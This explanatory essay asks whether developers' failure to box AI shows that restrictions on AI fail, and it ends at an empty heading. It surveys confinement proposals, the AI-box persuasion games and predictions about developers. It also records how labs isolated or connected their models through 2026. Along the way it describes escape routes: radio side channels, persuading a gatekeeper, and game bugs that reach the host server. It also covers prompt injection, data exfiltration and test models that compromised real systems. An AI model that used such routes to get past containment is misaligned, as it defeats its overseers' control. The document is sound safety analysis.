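# How much the non-adoption of AI boxing tells us about whether restrictions on AI fail

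## What AI boxing was, and the argument built on its absence

AI boxing is the proposal to run a powerful AI on an isolated computer, with so few channels in and out that the AI can affect the world only through the people who operate it. In the simplest version, the computer has no network connection and a single text screen, where a human gatekeeper types questions, reads the answers and decides what to do about them. The gatekeeper could also free the AI, for instance by plugging in a network cable, so the scheme depends on nobody doing that until the AI's makers have good reason to trust it.

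AI boxing is appealing because an AI with bad goals might do no harm if it cannot act on them. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI, boxing is difficult because the AI may escape on its own or may persuade someone to let it out.

Companies that went on to build powerful AI connected it to the internet instead of boxing it, and some writers treat this as evidence that restrictions on AI do not last. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what was originally proposed, and "boxing" has meant several different things.

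### Boxes, air gaps, sandboxes and oracles

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer from the internet and all other networks. The simplest AI box, a sealed machine, has an air gap, but an air gap alone is not enough to make a box. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, point out that it does not stop a program from corrupting test data or altering the hardware it runs on. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability at most intellectual tasks.) Developers may also break the air gap by connecting the machine to a network to get round a technical problem. Even without a connection, a running computer gives off radio signals, which a clever enough program could shape into messages by adjusting its own computation.

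A sandbox is weaker than physical disconnection. It is software, such as that built into the Chrome browser, that limits which files, connections and other resources a program can reach on an otherwise ordinary computer. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer inside another, provides similar isolation. Both depend on code that has flaws. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing or virtualization product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

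*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The term "oracle AI" describes what a system does, whereas boxing concerns where it runs. The two fit together well, since an AI that only answers questions loses little by having only a text screen. But an oracle could run on a networked server, and a sealed machine could hold an AI built for another purpose.

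### From a chat-room game to containers for testing

The idea of confining a superhuman machine and safely studying its output goes back at least to the engineer Eric Drexler in 1986. By 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was arguing that confinement would be impractical in the long run. The best-known episode in the debate is a series of role-playing games that began in 2002.

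Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, was arguing with people who favoured boxing and thought a gatekeeper could always refuse to let the AI out. Yudkowsky thought that a mind both faster and better than a human one could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. He offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, with a doubter as gatekeeper, and to pay the gatekeeper a small sum if he was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell accepted in March 2002, for $10, and David McFadzean in July, for $20, and both let him out.

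After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a protocol. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately and voluntarily releases it. Granting a read-only internet connection that can only request web pages does not count as a release, although Yudkowsky lists this among the things a real AI could obviously use to escape. If giving an AI something it could use to escape counts as releasing it, an AI with a web browser is already out of the box.

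The protocol also forbids both players to reveal what they said, so outsiders cannot examine how the AI player won. The LessWrong wiki lists five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by another player, Justin Corwin, and the AI player got out in many of them but not all. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached him, whereas Corwin approached his own and set no time limit. The evidence is thin because it consists of a few dozen chats between humans, with most of the details secret. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games acted out a thought experiment about only whether a single determined gatekeeper can resist persuasion. Yudkowsky set aside lax security and technical escape, and the games did not address whether a company would use a box at all.

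In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described another form of AI boxing, in which AI would be created inside a simulated world that nothing could leak out of, and watched there until its makers could tell whether it was benign. He called this ideal the "leakproof singularity" (the singularity being a runaway growth in machine intelligence) but argued that it was unachievable. The simulated world is pointless unless people outside can observe it, and whatever they observe is information that has leaked out. A superintelligent system that understood some human psychology could then work out what to show them so that they would release it. Chalmers therefore argued that information must not leak in either, so the AI's makers should not talk to it, should keep human writing away from it, and should leave as few signs as possible that its world has a designer.

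Chalmers thought even this would fail against a superintelligence that wanted to leave. He still advised developers to start in virtual worlds, because an imperfect barrier might hold earlier and weaker systems for a while. He therefore offered a thought experiment and a recommendation. His conditions are also far stricter than cutting off internet access. Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they break his rule against information leaking in before anyone connects them to anything.

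Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, turned Chalmers's puzzle into a technical problem in computer security. He defined an "AI confinement problem", reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, and proposed a more secure protocol. His aim was modest, since the protocol might only delay the harm while people got some benefit from the system. The 2012 oracle paper also analysed and criticised various ways to control a question-answering AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous, which does little to promote oracles to developers.

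Babcock and colleagues also wrote a technical analysis, but they wanted the box for a different purpose, which was to test an AI whose abilities and motives researchers did not yet know. They worried that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves." Their example is an AGI trained to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in a Mario game that let them run their own code, which can set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number its four-byte field can hold. A capable AGI might find the same bugs. If the surrounding software stores scores in a wider format, the AGI could get an even higher score, and doing so may take it out of the simulated game console and onto the server underneath. It could do all this just to score more points, without wanting to escape.

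Besides disconnecting the AGI from the network, a suitable container must block unintended communication channels, keep log files out of the AGI's control, shut the AGI down when it misbehaves, return the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and prevent experiments running side by side from signalling to one another. No software available in 2016 did all of this. The proposal was to layer ordinary security tools, so that an AGI that broke through one would face the next and set off an alarm.

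The 2017 paper recommends boxing more plainly than the others in the group, though its advice was for safety researchers who might write container software, not the heads of AI companies. It uses "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" interchangeably. It describes a container as a tool for developing and testing an AI, not a long-term solution. The container is needed only until the AI has better protections, which are that it has learned what humans value and does not resist correction. So a developer who tested a system in isolation, established that it had both properties, and then put it on the internet would have followed the paper's advice.

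### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues thought the measures in earlier work were too burdensome for a competitive project to adopt, and they graded containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment takes little effort, about as much as developing and using a software library. Medium containment noticeably compromises the system's performance or ease of development. Heavy containment severely hinders performance, development or usefulness. The table combines the examples from their two papers.

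| Grade | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small | An off-button within easy reach; network firewalls; virtual machines; software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable | Specialized hardware; live supervision by an outside system, with regular drills; stopping the AI from building up information about its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe | Output limited to a few multiple-choice or yes/no answers; running the AI as an encrypted computation; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

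In one severe form of AI boxing, the operators rule out manipulation by accepting only a handful of yes/no answers and securely shuffling them before anyone reads them, so that the AI cannot string them together into a message. An AI under those conditions could hardly persuade anyone to release it, but it also could not write a program, explain a diagnosis or draft a letter.

The sealed machine with its gatekeeper belongs at or near the heavy end. A model that runs in a virtual machine behind a firewall has light containment, and few people in the 2002 debate would have recognized it as boxed. Anyone who says that developers did not box their AI therefore needs to specify which grade they mean. The authors also matched the grade to the danger. They thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016, and the most that anyone was likely to adopt, but probably not enough for systems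 that had demonstrated an ability to improve themselves.

Safer containment usually places a greater burden on developers, but the relationship is loose. The 2017 paper defines heavy containment by its strength, requiring strong theoretical reason to believe that it would hold a superintelligence. An air gap burdens developers significantly but does little for most of what a container has to do. The grades describe a measure's burden at a given time, and engineering can reduce that burden. For example, a reliable mechanism that does not work with researchers' preferred tools counts as medium only until somebody makes it compatible.

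The If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a harsher account of the trade-off on a page titled *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* According to the page, developers could easily keep an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but the AI would then be safe and useless. In the page's example, the AI may talk to one person, Alice, in the hope that she will bring out some miraculous new technology. To build something no human could have designed, Alice will have to carry out many steps she does not understand, and the AI will then be able to act on the world through her.

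The argument is persuasive for inventions that nobody can check, but much less so where checking is easy. For example, a mathematical proof in a form that a small, trusted program can verify is useful, passes through a narrow channel, and does not require the reader to trust its author, as long as the program has no bugs that the proof could exploit. How much usefulness a box destroys depends on what the owner wants the AI to do. A company that wants to sell an assistant that reads customers' email and searches the web would lose nearly all of it.

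### The argument

Most of the early writing asked whether a box would hold. The argument built on the absence of boxing is about whether anyone would use one, and what it means that they did not. In full it runs like this:

1. People expected the developers of powerful AI to isolate it.
2. Developers did not isolate it. They connected their models to the internet and gave them tools.
3. So voluntary restrictions on AI give way to usefulness and competition.
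4. So legally enforced restrictions on AI will probably give way too.

If Anyone Builds It has the clearest version of the opening steps. It says that fifteen years ago sceptics objected that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI much freedom of action, and that the idea of a laboratory keeping its AI in a box now seems quaint. It also supports step 3 by arguing that an AI that can read email and use the web makes more money, and that a company that held its AI back would leave the future to a more reckless rival. It does not go on to step 4, which is a claim about law and needs separate support.

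The argument can fail at step 2, because the non-adoption of boxing may not count as the failure of a restriction. A restriction can fail only after someone has put it into practice. If no developer ever adopted boxing, then no developer dropped it under pressure and no AI broke out of it, so boxing looks more like a proposal that nobody took up. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that whatever stopped developers from starting would probably have made them stop later. But that is a guess, and it is weaker evidence than a record of developers building boxes and then giving them up. Also, if the proposal was to contain systems during testing, or only once they reached a dangerous level of ability, an ordinary product with a web connection may not have gone against it.

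The argument is also weak in moving from step 2 to its conclusions. Step 3 generalizes from one exceptionally burdensome measure to all voluntary restrictions, including light ones that demand almost nothing of developers. Step 4 then extends the lesson to law. Part of the explanation for step 2 was that a cautious company would lose to its rivals. A law that also binds those rivals removes much of that pressure, at least among the companies it covers, but it doesn't make a boxed AI more useful. The strength of the inference about law therefore depends on how much of the developers' choice came from fear of competitors and how much came from a connected AI being worth more to its owner.

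## What people predicted, and whether anyone asked developers to box their systems

The argument from the absence of boxing begins with the claim that people expected developers to isolate powerful AI. "Expected" could mean that people forecast that developers would box their AI, that people recommended it, or that a developer committed to it. A wrong forecast shows that the forecaster misjudged developers. An ignored recommendation shows that its advocates had too little influence or gave poor advice. The argument depends on broken commitments, because only those would show a developer giving up a restriction it had accepted.

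### Optimists who trusted developers to be careful

It is hard to find anyone who predicted that developers would box their AI, although the prediction is well known. If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a 2025 book, attributes it to sceptics of fifteen years ago, or around 2010. Yudkowsky and Soares neither name nor quote these sceptics. Other people who worry about AI have retold the story in interviews, as a joke at the optimists' expense. The sceptics may well have existed, since Yudkowsky spent years arguing with people who favoured boxing. But the people who took part in his role-playing games were claiming that a gatekeeper could refuse to let the AI out, which is different from predicting that every company would use a box.

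Among named writers, the psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, extracted in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he argued that stories of AI catastrophe are self-refuting because they assume humans are clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. He expected engineers to treat AI like any other technology, developing it in small steps, testing it before use and continually adjusting it for safety.

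In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) complained that people who spread fear of AI imagine "outlandish technologies without obvious safeguards" and then announce that we must have safeguards. He thought this advice too obvious to count as a warning. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he wrote that an AI bent on power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless humans worked to give it control of much of the engineered world. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote that AI was developing gradually enough to leave plenty of time to build in fail-safe systems.

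Their claims were about testing, safeguards and control, and neither of them said that developers would keep AI off the internet. A company that tests a chatbot and then gives it a web browser has therefore not obviously proved them wrong. A weak point in Pinker's picture is that he treated the handover of control as a single act of idiocy that no sane engineer would commit. Companies can also hand over control gradually, in steps that are each useful and don't look foolish. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Microsoft and Apple promoting AI that sees users' email, photos and calendars.

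### Forecasts that developers would do without a box

The opposite forecast is much better documented. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys other researchers' proposals for keeping advanced AI safe, including boxing. They argue that a constraint that stops an AGI from doing harm also stops it from doing some of the things its owner wants. An AGI that can act freely would therefore serve its creators better, which makes it less likely that everyone will constrain theirs. They predicted only that boxing would not be universal. That was enough for their purposes because a single dangerous AGI outside a box could cause the catastrophe they feared.

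Sotala and Yampolskiy also wrote that "Oracle AIs are unlikely to remain as pure oracles for long." Their main example was high-frequency trading, where programs make decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for a human to approve each one. If one firm's AI recommends trades to a human and a rival's AI makes them directly, the rival will trade first. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw the same pressure in war. The US military wanted to move from having a human "in the loop", who must order each attack, to having one "on the loop", who watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Some missile-defence systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

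Sotala and Yampolskiy also gave reasons other than competition. Someone facing death from illness or defeat in war might free an AI they knew could be dangerous, because a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. Some designers might think that advanced minds deserve freedom. Even an oracle that stayed confined could end up making the decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited a warning about APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust such a program, they may start following its recommendations automatically, and colleagues may find those recommendations hard to challenge.

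Sotala and Yampolskiy were among those who foresaw the pressure on developers to do without boxes, but they still thought legal restrictions were worth trying. They described many obstacles to regulating AGI, including lobbying, secret development and the difficulty of getting every country to agree. But they also noted that many technologies had successfully come under international regulation, and they were "generally supportive of regulation".

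In 2016, Babcock and colleagues predicted that developers would probably not adopt anything beyond light containment. They thought that self-improving systems would need more, but they did not predict that developers would provide it. They also thought containment could fail without anyone deciding against it. A project with a narrower aim might unexpectedly produce the first system with human-level general intelligence, and its makers might then be running it without suitable safeguards.

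A year later Babcock and colleagues added that developers might adopt a container and then defeat it themselves. A researcher might "break something security-critical to work around a limitation" if the container got in the way of their work. They thought this would happen mainly if the container did not support the tools AI researchers already used or was too tedious to set up. They therefore wanted the people writing containers to work with AI researchers and test prototypes with them.

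Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, wrote in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) that it would be important to keep an AI close to general intelligence off the internet, because it could otherwise copy itself onto thousands of computers and become very hard to shut down. But Krakovna thought containment would probably be inconvenient enough that many researchers "would be tempted to skip" it. One practical reason was that large AI systems would probably run on computing clusters or in the cloud, which are harder to isolate than a single machine. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, most AI companies now train their models on online cloud services.

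Yudkowsky and Soares answer "They won't" to the question of whether developers can just keep the AI in a box, and add that boxing would not work anyway. By 2025, "They won't" described what companies were already doing. Around 2010, they say, they gave a different answer, that a safe box makes the AI useless. This implies that companies would not box their AI, since few will pay for a useless machine. But they do not quote anyone from that time, including themselves, predicting that companies would connect their models to the internet. They deserve less credit for "They won't" than the people who wrote something similar in 2015 and 2016. They also make an exception for training, saying that companies do not give models internet access then, although the computers that do the training are online.

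Lukas Gloor, who writes about AI risk, admitted after the release of ChatGPT that he had not foreseen how companies would deploy AI. He remembered people in early discussions spending a lot of effort on whether a superhuman AI could escape and reach the internet. He knew of nobody who had described a more ordinary future, in which companies release steadily better tools for profit, connect them to the internet, and get so used to releasing models that they find it hard to stop when safety tests show that one is dangerous. Gloor thought that foreseeing this earlier would have given people more time to prepare, for instance by tying safety tests to an industry-wide slowdown.

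Sotala replied that something like this had always been one of his default scenarios, and quoted the 2015 survey. He also pointed to a diagram he had published in 2018, which showed escape from a box as only one way for an AI to get loose, and as irrelevant if its owner had already released it. Another participant joked that Sotala was to blame for people missing this, because he had put it in chapter 22 of a book.

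The 2015 text supports Sotala's account of the incentive to release AI. It also describes companies automating more and more work with increasingly capable systems, which covers part of the gradual path that Gloor had missed. Sotala conceded that he had not foreseen the culture of releasing models, because it depended on the idea of one general model, trained in advance, that anyone could apply to almost anything. Gloor's regret was mostly about that culture, so the two disagreed less than it first appears.

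### Whether anyone asked for boxing

In 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which would let ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' websites. This dismayed some people who worried about AI. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4 Plugs In* (2023) thought these people were partly to blame. In the commenter's account, Yudkowsky warned that AI would kill everyone, technology optimists suggested putting it in a box, and Yudkowsky explained, correctly and persuasively, why that would not work. Twenty years later, the account continues, the optimists agreed and did not bother with a box, and the safety advocates were shocked. The commenter found it strange to complain that something had not happened "when no one ever said 'this needs to happen.'"

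The commenter was speaking partly from experience. A year earlier, this person had proposed training an AI on data that contained nothing about humans or computers, testing it in a sandbox, and selling the art and games it made after checking them for hidden dangers. The AI would earn less than one connected to the internet, but it would be much safer, and researchers could study it in the meantime. Safety researchers replied that the plan might gain a little time but would not contain the most capable systems. A few months later, they thought it sounded reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

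Others in the discussion agreed with the complaint. One called the neglect of boxing the alignment community's largest failure so far. Another objected to Yudkowsky's habit of dismissing any security measure he could find a hole in, because a flawed barrier might still slow an AI down or give some warning.

Taken literally, the claim that no one ever said AI boxing needed to happen is false. In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that physical methods of control "should be implemented in all cases", although these would not be enough to make an oracle safe. The idea also reached the popular press. Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012) relayed a report of an expert's proposals, which included running the AI in a virtual machine on a computer with no internet access. If all else failed, researchers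 could slow its processors, reset it regularly or cut the power.

Sotala and Yampolskiy listed confinement among the most promising approaches for the medium term and thought it had value "as a first line of defense". They wanted someone to write cheap, easy-to-install software for confining AI, because a team that created AGI by accident might have spent little on security, but its AGI might still be weak enough for a simple box to hold. They were "somewhat cautious" in recommending this because they worried that a simple box would make a team think it had done its duty. They therefore recommended boxing with reservations and also predicted that not everyone would use it, and these two positions are consistent.

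One surprising recommendation came from Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, the company that launched the plugins. In 2015, before OpenAI was founded, his *Machine intelligence, part 2* called on governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. It suggested that "beyond a certain checkpoint" the law could require developers to work only on air-gapped computers. Altman also suggested that a human should have to approve each round of software improving itself, and that outsiders should review parts of the code. He proposed that the first superhuman AI should have a rule against affecting the world, except to detect other such systems.

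Altman thought the development safeguards were worth trying, but he doubted they would stop anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link in the strategy", and he referred readers to the AI-in-a-box thought experiments. His post doesn't fit well with the commenter's history, in which optimists heard that boxing would not work and lost interest. Altman had heard this, largely accepted it, and recommended air gaps anyway. If he later changed his mind, the post gives no reason to think that Yudkowsky's arguments were the cause. He may not have changed his mind, since he never said where the checkpoint was and could have thought in 2023 that GPT-4 was well short of it.

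The weaker complaint that hardly anyone put pressure on companies is more plausible. Armstrong et al., Sotala and Yampolskiy, and Babcock et al. wrote mostly for other researchers, while Altman addressed governments. None of them called on a particular company to keep a particular product offline. There was only a little opposition of that kind. When one LessWrong participant said that nobody advocated boxing any more, another replied that this history was inaccurate. According to the reply, most people there agreed that a box would not hold an improving AI for long, but not that boxing was pointless, since a good box might give people extra months or even years. The reply also mentioned a recent discussion of WebGPT, OpenAI's model for searching the web, in which people had argued against giving AI internet access.

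Most of these recommendations also came with conditions that a chatbot in 2023 did not clearly meet. Krakovna wanted isolation for AI "in the vicinity of general intelligence", and Babcock and colleagues wanted containers only for development and testing. OpenAI could have followed all this advice and still launched the plugins.

The commenter who made the complaint wondered whether a real campaign might have delayed the plugins by a year or two, but admitted that nobody can know. Even the participant who called the neglect of boxing the community's largest failure thought that OpenAI and other AI companies would probably have resisted, because they wanted to build the most capable systems they could. Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument supports this view. A campaign might have won lighter measures, such as more isolation during testing, which would have cost the companies much less than keeping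 their products offline.

Nobody in these disputes points to a developer that promised to box its models. Altman's post comes closest, but it was a suggestion to governments, written before he ran an AI company. He thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for reading drafts of it, but that did not commit Amodei to boxing.

### Which forecasts came true

The forecast that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a powerful AI to the internet was wrong, though the sceptics of 2010 may not have made it as flatly as their opponents remember. Pinker and Shermer's prediction that developers would test AI and build in safeguards is harder to judge, because developers could do both and still give an AI internet access. Pinker's confidence that people would not help an AI out of its vat looks much worse, since companies now compete to connect AI to as many things as they can.

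Sotala and Yampolskiy's forecast that constraints would probably not be universal came true, though a single careless company would have been enough to prove them right. Their forecast about oracles was also fairly accurate. Mowshowitz explained that GPT-4 at first could not interact with the world beyond its chat window, which made it something like an oracle, and OpenAI soon gave it a browser. The match is imperfect because the chat window did little to confine GPT-4. As Mowshowitz pointed out, programmers could already connect it to other software through OpenAI's programming interface. The 2015 survey's examples, split-second trading and missile defence, were also a poor guide to where the change would come. With the plugins, it came in a consumer product, where a human could easily have approved each step and speed mattered much less than convenience.

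Krakovna was right that isolation would be inconvenient and that large systems would run in the cloud. For the AI products of the early 2020s, Babcock and colleagues were also right that developers would not go beyond light containment. Neither forecast shows what developers would do with a system they considered dangerous, and connecting ChatGPT to travel websites in 2023 did not test that.

The failed forecast that developers would box their AI systems was a prediction about other people's behaviour, and no company had agreed to do so. The failure is a reason to trust the optimists less when they predict what companies will do. It is not yet an example of a failed policy, because nobody had adopted the policy.

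## What developers did before mid-2026

Between 2021 and mid-2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic gave their models increasing access to the internet while isolating parts of what the models did. They described both in launch posts, research papers and system cards, which are safety documents released with a model. These documents are good evidence of what the companies did and which risks they were willing to discuss, but weaker evidence of their motives.

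### From a search box to a user's inbox

In December 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that could look things up online. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes its text-only browser. The model could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow links, move around a page, and quote passages as references. The browser ignored any other command, so the model could not fill in forms and therefore could not post comments or buy anything.

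OpenAI gave the model a browser mainly to improve its accuracy. Language models tend to invent facts about obscure subjects, and OpenAI hoped that a model that searched for answers and cited its sources would be more truthful and easier to check. Nakano and colleagues thank Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who both work on AI safety, for suggesting the project, so some of the push to put a model online came from people who worried about AI.

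The researchers also considered that a model able to submit forms might edit Wikipedia to create a respectable-looking source for its answer. If it ever stumbled on this trick, training would probably reinforce it. They judged the actual risk very low because the browser did not allow such actions and the model was far too weak to get round that restriction. For more capable models they cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so they knew of the older debate about containing AI. They thought the burden of proving safety should rise with a model's abilities, "even at train time", and suggested tripwire tests to catch a model exploiting its access. OpenAI added that it was working on internal safeguards.

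WebGPT's internet connection was much like the read-only one that Yudkowsky's game rules allowed, although he thought a real AI could use such a connection to escape. OpenAI's researchers accepted that a capable enough system might do so, but went ahead because WebGPT was not that capable.

WebGPT was a research prototype. Microsoft gave the public a chatbot that drew on the live web when it launched a new version of Bing on 7 February 2023. Microsoft (2023) estimated that half of the 10 billion searches made each day went unanswered, because people asked complex questions of a tool that was best at finding websites. The chatbot had less control over its web connection than WebGPT. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the search engine ran the searches and passed the top results to the model, which wrote an answer from them.

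Microsoft mostly discussed risks from what the chatbot might tell people. It measured how often the chatbot produced harmful content, made claims that its search results did not support, or gave in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. It admitted users gradually from a waiting list, and it capped the length of conversations after very long ones went off course. Microsoft said it worked this way because "this can't be done solely in the lab", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. A box is meant to delay contact with the outside world until testing is over, whereas Microsoft treated contact with the public as part of the testing.

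OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT about six weeks later, on 23 March. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), users had been asking for them since ChatGPT came out. Plugins could supply recent information, which would reduce invented answers, and could also book flights or order food. OpenAI's own browser plugin could only make GET requests, which retrieve web pages, and could not submit forms. OpenAI noted that this limit reduced some risks but did not eliminate them.

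Plugins from other companies could do more. OpenAI's testers found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent emails, get round safety restrictions or misuse information sent to them. They could also carry out prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that "mistaken or misaligned actions" by the model could do more harm as its range of uses grew, which is close to the worry behind boxing. It responded by rolling plugins out gradually and limiting their risky behaviour.

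The same launch included a tool that ran code written by ChatGPT, which OpenAI cut off from the internet so that the code would not have unintended effects in the real world. The AI safety researcher known as davidad (2023) pointed out that OpenAI was also connecting ChatGPT to Zapier, a service that could perform over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. The criticism is largely fair, since isolating one tool does little if the model can act online through another. But a plugin is still more restricted than an open internet connection, which lets a program do almost anything online, because the plugin offers a fixed list of actions that its maker has chosen and can monitor.

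Anthropic went further in October 2024 and released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the cursor and typing. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, this would open up a huge range of uses because so much work happens on computers. The model was still clumsy, scoring 14.9% on a test where people usually score 70–75%. Anthropic's main worries were prompt injection and deliberate misuse, including around the coming US elections.

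Anthropic also argued that it was safer to release computer use early. Its policy required stricter protections for models that posed catastrophic risks, and this model did not need them. An early release would reveal problems while the stakes were low, instead of when a much more dangerous model first learned to use a computer. On this view, connecting weak models early is a precaution. But customers will be used to connected models by the time a dangerous one arrives, which will make it harder for a developer to isolate that one.

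By July 2025 OpenAI had combined several of these abilities in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI said it merged its web-browsing agent, Operator, with its research tool because many people were giving Operator requests that suited the research tool better. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the merged agent could click and type in a browser, run code in a terminal, and connect to outside applications, which could include a user's email and files.

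OpenAI considered three main risks from its new agent: prompt injection, mistakes such as buying the wrong product, and harmful requests from users. It trained the agent to ask before sending an email or completing a purchase. In sensitive places, such as a bank account, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. Its terminal could download only images and certain datasets. In one set of tests, attackers tried to make the agent fetch private information and send it to them. The model resisted 67% of the time, whereas Operator had resisted 58% of the time when it ran on 4o and 75% when it ran on o3. These figures are for the models without OpenAI's other defences.

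OpenAI also treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. That classification triggered extra safeguards, but OpenAI still released the agent with its browser.

These companies mostly gave usefulness as their reason for opening their models to the internet. Microsoft did not mention Google in its Bing launch post. But companies have little reason to tell customers that they fear a rival, so we can't tell from the launch posts how much competition mattered. WebGPT is more informative, because it was a prototype and OpenAI still thought putting it online was worth some risk.

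### The isolation that developers used

In 2023 OpenAI called the lack of internet access in ChatGPT's code tool "the right initial tradeoff", suggesting that the restriction might not last. Nearly three years later, the programmer Simon Willison reported in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (2026) that programs running there still could not connect freely to the internet. OpenAI had loosened the restriction since 2023. Programs could install standard software packages, but only through OpenAI's own relay, and a separate mechanism could download files from certain public addresses.

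OpenAI loosened a similar barrier much faster in Codex, an agent that writes software on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (16 May 2025), each agent worked in its own sandboxed container, and OpenAI switched off the internet connection before the agent took control. Without a connection, the agent could not attack websites, delete remote data by mistake, read malicious instructions online or send a customer's code to a stranger.

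On 3 June, 18 days later, Altman announced that Codex could have internet access. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, explained that it was off by default and that users who turned it on could choose which sites the agent could reach. OpenAI warned them about prompt injection and stolen code, two of the dangers that the original block had guarded against. Willison thought the approach sensible, but he noted that any of the 71 domains on the ready-made list of permitted sites might offer a way to smuggle data out.

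Anthropic turned to sandboxes partly because asking people for permission worked badly. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, reports that its programming agent, Claude Code, at first had to ask before changing files, running commands or going online. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could work largely without interruption, as long as it changed files only in the user's workspace and stayed off the network. Permission requests fell by 84%. Containment made the product more convenient, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep it. But Anthropic warned users that the sandbox restricted only the commands the agent ran, and that file-editing tools and add-ons worked directly on the user's computer.

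Anthropic at first ran all of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic thought this change reduced security only slightly. An outsider also showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The barrier let the documents through because they were going to Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork had to contact to work.

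Developers isolated training less consistently. When Anthropic taught Claude to use a computer, it used a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and withheld internet access for safety reasons. If Anyone Builds It claims that models train without internet access, which was true in this case. But WebGPT browsed the live web during training. The computers used for training may also have had fairly open internet access. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, which suggests that this had not always been the default.

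Testing was also only partly isolated. Anthropic ran its tests of hacking ability on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, but isolation from the internet was less reliable. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* dates one such case to January 2026 and reports that Anthropic did not discover it until August. After these incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set out a rule that such tests should run offline by default.

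By May 2025, Anthropic was also limiting how fast data could leave its systems, to protect its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights take up a lot of space, so a slow connection gives security staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days to copy. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits over time. It also introduced systems that require two people to authorize an action.

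Developers took these measures to defend against human thieves. A limit on outgoing data would also slow an AI that tried to copy itself onto other computers, which Krakovna worried about in 2015. But it would not prevent an AI from doing harm through short messages.

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. This access made Anthropic's developers more productive. The company thought that better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but that the possible damage from a failure had grown.

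Anthropic was more careful with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company for the first time reviewed a model for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, to check that it would not damage internal systems. The review was similar in spirit to the containers that Babcock and colleagues proposed for testing, but it was short. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

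In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public and offered it to selected organizations for defensive security work. Giving up general sales of its best model was costly, but the restriction limited who could use the model and for what purpose, not what the model could connect to.

### How much containment there was at each stage

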